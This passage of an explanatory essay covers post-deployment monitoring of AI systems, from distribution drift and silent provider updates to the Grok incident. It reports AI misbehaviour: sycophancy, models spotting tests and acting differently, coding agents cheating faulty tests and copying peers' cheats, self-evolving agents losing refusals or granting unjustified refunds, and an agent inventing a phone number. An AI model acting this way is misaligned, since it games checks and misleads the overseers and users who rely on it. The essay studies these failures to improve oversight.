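# Monitoring deployed AI systems over time and agreeing how to respond to unintended behaviour

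## What it means to monitor an AI system after release

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves once people use it for real work. Developers test a system before release under conditions they choose, but users then give it questions, documents and software that the developers never tried. Monitoring lets a developer, a business customer or a public authority find out whether the system still behaves as it did in the tests, and whether that behaviour was acceptable in the first place.

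Monitoring products after release is an older idea than AI. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines across the population once they are on sale. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) cited this as a precedent when it called for something similar for AI. Software companies were converging on automated checks of their running programs by about 2008. AI systems are harder to monitor than ordinary software, partly because of how developers make them.

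### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights through training rather than by hand. A developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model works through that data while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model on selected examples and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Developers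 typically alternate post-training with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

The public uses AI systems, which consist of one or more models and the components built around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A system usually includes standing instructions that the user never sees. It often also has filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools such as a web browser or a database connection. A system that can take actions through its tools as well as produce text is an agent. A second company may add its own components, as when a retailer runs its customer-service assistant on another firm's model. Editing the instructions or loosening a filter can change what the system does even if the model's weights stay the same.

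Deployment is the period when a system is in use, at least partly, outside development. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall published models and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Even when the developer hosts the model, knowledge of what happens is spread across several parties. Stein and Dunlop distinguish the host that makes the model available, the company that builds an application on it, the application's users, and the people its outputs affect. The host may know which companies use the model, and the application company knows what the product is for. A job applicant whom the system wrongly screened out may know about the harm, but she may not know that an AI system was involved.

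### What a passed test covers

In open-world deployment, nobody can list the inputs, users and tasks in advance, so an AI system will meet some that it was not tested on. A test result would be enough if the system were closed, meaning that it stayed as it was tested and met only the kinds of input it was tested on. *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook version of this assumption, in which the developer trains a model to sort inputs into categories, stops changing it, and assumes that every category it will meet in use appeared in training. A simple classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other.

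Current language models nearly meet the first half of the definition, but not the second. Their developers mostly leave the weights unchanged between releases because, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains, training on new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. With continual learning, which updates the weights from new data during use, models would no longer meet the first half either.

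An imaginary online shop puts an assistant on its website. The shop rents a model, writes the instructions, connects the assistant to its returns policy and order database, and lets it issue refunds of up to £50. Before launch, the staff write 1,000 questions about deliveries and returns, and the assistant handles every one correctly. Even if real conversations are just like the test questions, this perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. A system that fails a proportion *p* of the time answers *n* independent questions correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5% when *n* = 1,000 and *p* is about 0.003. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.3% could mean 60 failures a day.

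Real conversations will differ from the test questions, though. One customer pastes in a long letter from her bank. Another writes half in Polish, and a third asks whether a food supplement is safe to take with heart medication. In January the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and for a week the assistant keeps reading the old policy. Someone discovers that a refund request goes through if it is written as if it came from the shop's manager. The thousand test questions cover none of this. Even a question from the test can get a different answer tomorrow, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

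*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes two weaknesses in testing AI models. Tests can miss unintended behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed the sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) of its GPT-4o model, which affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. When the evaluation company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

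Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks (standard sets of automatically scored tasks) understate ability when a capable agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It argues that they also overstate ability, because developers can optimise for anything precise enough to score. To test an agent outside the laboratory, Kapoor and colleagues had one write a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's real review process. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login credentials were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and about $975 of the $1,000 cost went on repeatedly checking whether the review had finished. A test of coding skill would not normally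 check for either problem. This was a single run, so it gives little evidence of how often such problems occur.

Some researchers think the limit exists in principle. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. It presented the proof as support for securing AI systems by continuously monitoring and updating them. The shop's case for monitoring does not depend on the proof.

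### Intended by whom?

A monitor is a program or person that checks a system's inputs, outputs or actions for signs of trouble, by comparing them either with the system's own past or with a statement of what the system is supposed to do. If 2% of the shop's conversations ended in a refund during the first month, that figure can serve as a baseline, and a change over time relative to the baseline is called drift. Drift doesn't always mean something is wrong, since refunds may double after Christmas while the assistant works as intended. An assistant that has misread the policy since launch shows no drift, because the error is already part of the baseline.

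Statements of intent take several forms. A developer's specification describes the behaviour it wants from its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, adds the intended purpose for which a provider has had its system assessed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a later change can count as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it alters that purpose.

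A system has to do more than meet its written specification. Casper and Mindermann use the engineering term verification for checking that a system meets its specification, and validation for checking that the specification and the finished system serve the user, the developer or society. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to offer refunds only to customers who mention the returns policy. The assistant always obeys, so it passes verification, but customers who have never read the policy don't get refunds they are owed.

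Here the shop and its customers want different things, and the model's developer may want something else, such as an assistant that never misleads anyone. A system can please one of them by failing another. Casper and Mindermann note that training a chatbot to give answers users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions, which the users themselves would rate as a success. They think people will always disagree about how AI should behave, although voting and similar procedures can settle particular cases in a way most people accept.

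Whoever writes the monitoring rule therefore decides whose intent counts. Three US agencies made such a choice in October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. (NSA is the national signals-intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. US government documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI".) The definition sensibly covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, since a shop is unlikely to write down that its assistant must not delete the order database. But the definition does not cover an agent that cheats customers on the operator's instructions.

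The rule then has to be written so that a monitor can count violations of it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating properties such as safety and fairness as constraints, and auditing as the statistical problem of tracking how often a deployed system breaks them. For the shop, a constraint might be that no more than one refund in 500 goes to someone the policy excludes. A rule such as "treat upset customers decently" is much harder to turn into a constraint.

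### What NIST learned from practitioners

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports what NIST's AI centre heard when it asked people who monitor AI systems how they do it. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal officials, one for 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 participants in NIST's AI Consortium. The attendance numbers are approximate, because these figures add up to 216, but elsewhere the team gives a total of more than 250 and thanks about 200 outside experts. The team also reviewed 87 papers, up from an initial 23. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, working from a draft list of categories. Staff had drawn up the list with suggestions from three language models, and workshop participants then criticised it.

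Rao and colleagues count any measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, but leave out studies of the wider economy and of how many people adopt AI. They define six categories, each with a question. The examples in the right-hand column apply the categories to the imaginary shop.

| Category | Question | What the shop might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of answers that match the current returns policy |
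| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed database look-ups |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand the answers and know they come from software |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick it into paying refunds |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether stored conversations comply with privacy law |
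| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers regularly fare worse |

Almost everyone consulted agreed that monitoring is necessary, but Rao and colleagues found that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still "nascent". When monitoring functionality, people mostly know what they want to watch but lack good ways of doing it. They often have no set of known correct answers to compare outputs with, and teams have not agreed how large a deviation should trigger a review. When monitoring compliance, they are mainly unsure what to look for.

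Other obstacles apply to all six. Conversation logs contain private information. Close monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to disclose failures that might embarrass them. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the companies deploying it tell it. Participants raised basic questions that nobody could settle, including who should do the monitoring, how often, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

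The word "incident" has no fixed meaning. Broadly, it is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Legal definitions are narrower. Some harms involve no event; low-level harm across a large population, for example, can continue for a long time without anyone having an incident to report. One paper in the NIST review raised the question of how a reporting system could register harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case.

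The NIST study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence of how common each difficulty is, because the team chose many of the participants and papers. It also did not measure how many companies monitor their systems or how well. Human factors, for instance, took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject, but it could equally reflect who attended. The review included no papers published after June 2025, but in November 2026 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reported on a separate workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

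### From a change to a joint response

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the problems it finds. Suppose the shop's supplier updates the model and the assistant begins to approve refunds that the policy excludes. A monitor might detect the rise in refunds, or an accountant might notice it a month later. The shop then reports the fault to the developer, and to a regulator if the harm is serious enough for the law to require it. To correct the fault, the shop can switch off the refund tool, and the developer can restore the earlier version of the model, which is called a rollback.

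The developer may also find that thousands of other businesses across dozens of countries are running the same update, including some that use it to book hospital appointments. Someone must then decide whether to escalate the matter, which means passing it to a higher authority or to other governments.

NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work differently, into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and those organisations can often contain a fault before it reaches the public. With a deployed system, the fault may already be causing harm, and reporting and correction tend to overlap. For example, the shop can disable refunds in minutes, while the developer may need weeks to work out why the update went wrong. The repair also changes the system, so the shop has to measure the assistant again afterwards.

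## How behaviour changes without any learning from use

Most deployed language models keep the same weights from one release to the next, yet their measured performance can move a good deal in between. Some notation helps to separate the reasons. Let *x* be an input, such as a customer's question, and *y* an answer. P(*x*) is how often each input arrives. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer to that input, and Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the system outputs *y*. If each question has one right answer, then

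accuracy = Σₓ P(*x*) Σᵧ P(*y*|*x*) Q(*y*|*x*)

Accuracy can therefore change because people ask different things, the right answers change, or someone alters the system, which changes Q. It can also appear to change when none of these things has happened.

### Ordinary randomness

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score *z* for every token that could come next, and the system then draws one at random. The probability of drawing token *i* is e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the system nearly always draws the highest-scoring token, but some variation remains because the scores fluctuate even for identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, that the other requests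 in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, and that the next request may go to a different chip.

A score that moves from one day to the next is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) put just over 100 everyday tasks to models from seven companies once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. The scores moved enough to change the rankings, and the top three models often swapped places. Each task is worth about one percentage point, so chance differences in a few answers could reorder three closely matched models. A second run on the same day would have shown how much of the movement was due to chance.

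### A different mix of inputs

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers 95% of routine questions correctly but only 60% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of questions are unfamiliar, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The shop then starts selling abroad, customers ask about customs duties and foreign guarantees, and the share of unfamiliar questions rises to 40%. Accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%, even though the model has not changed. At 20,000 conversations a day, that is 3,800 wrong answers instead of 1,700.

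Statisticians call a change in P(*x*) covariate shift. If the shop tracks only the overall score, it may blame the model and go back to an earlier version, which would not help. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would still be 95% and 60%.

Moving a system to a new place can change its inputs all at once. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. They looked back over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).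 Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for every true one.

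The study compared one hospital's results with the developer's figures and did not follow the model over time, so it is evidence of a gap between the two, not of a change in performance over time. The mix of patients explains only part of the gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also points to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert at that point adds little to what they know.

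Performance clearly varies by location, though. The 2026 study compared Epic's original model with its replacement on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The replacement's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, after each site had adjusted it using its own past records. Even so, the risk score at which the replacement caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's alert threshold could get very different results. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

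### A different right answer

When the shop cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, the right answer to "Can I send this back after three weeks?" changed from yes to no. Statisticians call this kind of change in P(*y*|*x*) concept drift. It is harder to notice than a change in the mix of questions, because the incoming questions look the same as before. To detect it, someone has to check a fresh sample of answers against the current policy.

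Sometimes people change the definition of a right answer while the facts stay the same. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. If a hospital switched from one definition to the other, the model's measured accuracy would change immediately, even though the patients and scores were the same.

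### Users who learn the system

People change what they type once they know how a system responds. If the person who got a refund by posing as the shop's manager posts the trick online, such requests may go from one a month to hundreds a day. Honest customers may also paste in longer documents once they find that the assistant can read them, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists steadily longer prompts as a cause of worsening output.

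Users can also change how they act on the output. A nurse who has answered seven false sepsis alarms for every true one may respond more slowly to the next alarm. The model would be as accurate as before, but fewer patients would benefit.

User complaints are unreliable evidence that a model's behaviour has changed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss two possible explanations for reports that ChatGPT had declined. A popular one is that people notice more of its limitations the more they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that users work out by trial and error which prompts suit a model, and that those prompts may stop working when the provider changes it.

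### Changes made by the provider

A provider can alter Q in many ways. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, separate changes to the model itself, such as new weights or a compressed copy, from changes to the system around it. Apart from editing the instructions, filters or tools, a provider can change which documents the system searches, how much computing time it spends on an answer, and which model each question goes to. (Some providers also update weights using data from their users, which is a separate process.)

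*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, using the same questions and a low temperature for both versions. The most striking results came from the two mathematical tasks, which were to decide whether a number was prime and to count the "happy" numbers in a short range (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1).

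| Share of correct answers | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 got worse at questions about prime numbers between March and June, while GPT-3.5 got better. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the model did not follow the request, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

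Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers about happy numbers changed. Randomness cannot explain a change this large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that when Chen and colleagues queried the same version twice, its answers disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

The main criticism of the study is that it measured a change in behaviour, which many readers mistook for a loss of ability. Its first version tested only prime numbers, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither model was really checking for divisors. In their view, a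 model gets its abilities from pre-training, which developers don't repeat for an update, while cheaper later training changes how it responds.

The revised study by Chen and colleagues, which used equal numbers of primes and composites, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of GPT-4 in June. The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, which scores about half on a balanced test. The study gives less support to their account of March, because GPT-4 scored 84.0% and a model that always answered "prime" would have scored only half. The choice of composites probably explains much of this difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify the easy composites but not the hard ones.

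For a business, the distinction between a changed behaviour and a lost ability mostly affects the repair. New instructions may bring back the behaviour, but not the ability. Until someone writes those instructions, a program that depends on the old behaviour fails in either case.

Later studies have found sudden changes on other tasks. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months as they predicted the same electronic property of materials. One model's typical error shifted sharply in a single day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the endpoint (the address through which programs reach a model). In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. They tested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint twice, two months apart, and found "a complete reversal in behavior". The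 study used only 14 scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent a single letter and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Their method can detect tiny changes, but it doesn't reveal whether the provider altered the model or only its hardware, or whether the answers got any worse. None of the providers they asked about suspected changes would give details.

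Customers often can't look up which version of a model a general name, such as "gpt-5", currently refers to. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine AI providers. All nine put version labels on their models, but only two published a full list of general names and their current versions. None published enough for an outsider to match a response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it.

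Providers can miss the effects of their own changes. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. A new instruction told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of testing that instruction, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

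The reasoning setting may affect safety as well as quality. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that the original tests missed. Because Kaplan induced the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often commercial models have such faults.

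### Grok in July 2025

A well-known case of a changed instruction involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into the chatbot, which brought discarded instructions back into use, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok began posting extremist replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

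xAI then ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces its explanation. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. None of them asked for hate speech. On xAI's account, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other rules and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hateful ones.

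xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", Wccftech reported. That may be a fair description of what changed that night, but another model might have responded differently to those lines. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming old code, and outsiders could not repeat its experiments on the system as it was then. This was also not the only such lapse. Chauvin and colleagues count three occasions in 2025 when someone put altered instructions into the version of Grok on X, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them.

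### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in a team, each one reads what the others have written, so their work becomes part of its input. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating can spread this way, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions were not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Cheating meant producing the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

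Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats "rejected" reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows them how to pass the faulty test, which honest code never passes.

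The first cheating in these teams came largely from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they had that sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without the sentence.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One agent in each network was a planted cheater and 64 were planted honest agents. On one programming problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the other agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30%.

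The experiments with the shared record are strong evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid changed one thing at a time and the weights stayed fixed. Testing each agent alone would have missed the effect. The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours to agents. All the agents in a network worked on the same problem, and a problem that led more agents to cheat would also give each agent more cheating neighbours. The problem clearly mattered, because none of the 3,055 agents working on a second one cheated.

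Simulated networks like these can show that cheating can spread and what slows it down, but not how often it happens in real companies, where most tasks don't contain an impossible test and nobody plants the first cheat. The results also depend on the model. All the network agents ran gpt-5.6-luna, whereas in a separate experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used a different set-up in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. In that set-up, as Vaid notes, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They also found that agents built on small open models could induce cheating in stronger commercial ones, so if a company tests only its most capable agent, a weaker one could still lead that agent to cheat.

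## Systems that keep learning from use, and why tests of them expire

The online shop's assistant could learn from its customers in several ways. It could keep notes on past conversations and read them before it answers. The model's developer could collect customers' ratings and train the next release on them. Or the model's weights could change during use, so that one day's conversations alter the next day's model. A customer might get the same wrong answer in each case, but the shop's chances of finding and removing the cause would differ greatly.

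| What changes | What people can inspect | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes or documents, while the weights stay fixed | The text itself | They can delete an entry or the whole store, though summaries of it may survive elsewhere |
| Weights, in separate releases trained partly on user feedback | A fixed version, which they can test before release | They can restore the previous version if they kept it |
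| Weights, continually during use | A saved copy from one moment, and any record of the data behind the changes | They can return to a saved copy and lose everything learned since, but they can't reliably remove a single lesson |

Errors that come from an assistant's notes can be hard to undo, even though anyone can read the notes. Suppose the assistant writes down that one customer got a refund without a receipt, and later condenses a hundred such notes into a rule that refunds don't need receipts. The first note was true and harmless, and deleting it leaves the rule in place. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers on agents that update their own memory, tools or weights. They found plenty of work on blocking bad entries and containing their effects, but little on repairing what agents had derived from them or on retesting agents once they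 resumed learning.

Separate releases have a similar problem if one model's output becomes training data for the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a run of goblin metaphors in its models' answers to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The metaphors spread to answers given without the personality, and some of those answers went into later training data. OpenAI removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5, so it had to suppress the metaphors with an instruction in its programming agent. The metaphors did little harm, but a less visible fault could spread in the same way.

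### CodeBot

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) concerns the third row of the table. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its pre-release tests because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

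Barez suggests that three things could go wrong over six months without anyone attacking the system. CodeBot could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Users also argue with its refusals by explaining, often truthfully, that they test security for a living. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it could learn to give in. It could also learn to recognise signs of a test, such as formal wording and methodical probing, and behave more cautiously when they appear.

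A government institute tested the original model, M, but users now have M′, and next month they will have M″. The institute's report supports conclusions about M′ only if there are grounds for thinking the two models behave alike. How fast a report goes out of date is an empirical question. Barez compares the process to a half-life but gives no number. Learning could also make a system safer, for example if users kept correcting insecure code.

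Some users will try to teach a system bad behaviour. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay shows how quickly hostile users can find a system that takes its material from them, but it is poor evidence about drifting weights, because some of the worst messages repeated what users had told it to say.

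### Experiments on agents that update themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents that learn can become less safe without an attacker. One of their agents, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a set of ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes added to its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

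The weights stayed the same throughout, so removing the notes should restore the original behaviour. However, the experiment only compared agents with notes to agents without them, and a long prompt full of programming advice might weaken refusals whoever wrote it. A third group of agents with somebody else's notes would have helped to show whether it mattered that the agents wrote the notes themselves.

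In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records showed that a shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had worked in the past but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the records. The team also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then abruptly became unsafe. The logs show that shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. This is a plausible cause of the sudden change, though ten questions are too few to measure how unsafe the agent became.

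The pattern was different when learning changed a model's weights. Models that trained themselves on programming problems they had set became gradually less safe over 200 steps, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. This supports Barez's premise that training for skill can make a model less safe, at least in small models. It doesn't test his account of users arguing with refusals, because the models had no users.

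Inspecting an agent may not reveal a fault. Shao and colleagues let a program rearrange the steps a group of agents followed to write code, keeping whichever arrangement scored best. The winning arrangement looked innocuous, since it only produced three solutions and chose one, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step tended to prefer the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since included tests of memory and tools in a broader analysis of AI risks.

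### Why more frequent testing is not enough

A system that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests evaluators run to replace an expired report. Suppose evaluators send CodeBot 500 carefully worded requests for malware and mark each refusal as a good answer. CodeBot may learn to refuse carefully worded requests but still write malware for a hurried developer who asks casually. Its test score would rise without any improvement in ordinary use.

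In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose suspending learning during each test. One way is to copy the system's weights and notes, test the copy and then delete it, so the live system never receives the questions. Test results can still influence the system through the developer's decisions. If a developer tests hundreds of updates against the same questions and releases only those that pass, it is selecting for models that pass, even if no question enters the training data.

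A copy of a system can still recognise that it is being tested, as Claude 4.6 apparently did when Apollo Research examined it. Federico Cassano works at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says a model in training can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a user's real one, and behaves differently in the simulation. He gives no figures and is talking about training, but an evaluation run on a simulated computer would face the same difficulty.

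The number of versions to test is another obstacle. Pacchiardi and colleagues say evaluators should ideally test a system after every step of learning, but that this is infeasible when a general-purpose system learns often and separately for each user. If the shop's assistant kept separate notes on each of 50,000 customers, the shop would have 50,000 slightly different assistants to test.

### The mathematics of feedback

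A system can also alter the data it will later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on defaults that the previous model's predictions helped to cause.

Suppose the shop's assistant offers vouchers to unhappy customers and sets the amount by averaging what customers asked for in the previous round. If customers expect nothing, they ask for £10 on average. Word gets around, and each extra pound on offer raises the average request by *e* pounds. When the assistant offers θ, the average request is 10 + *e*θ, so the next offer is

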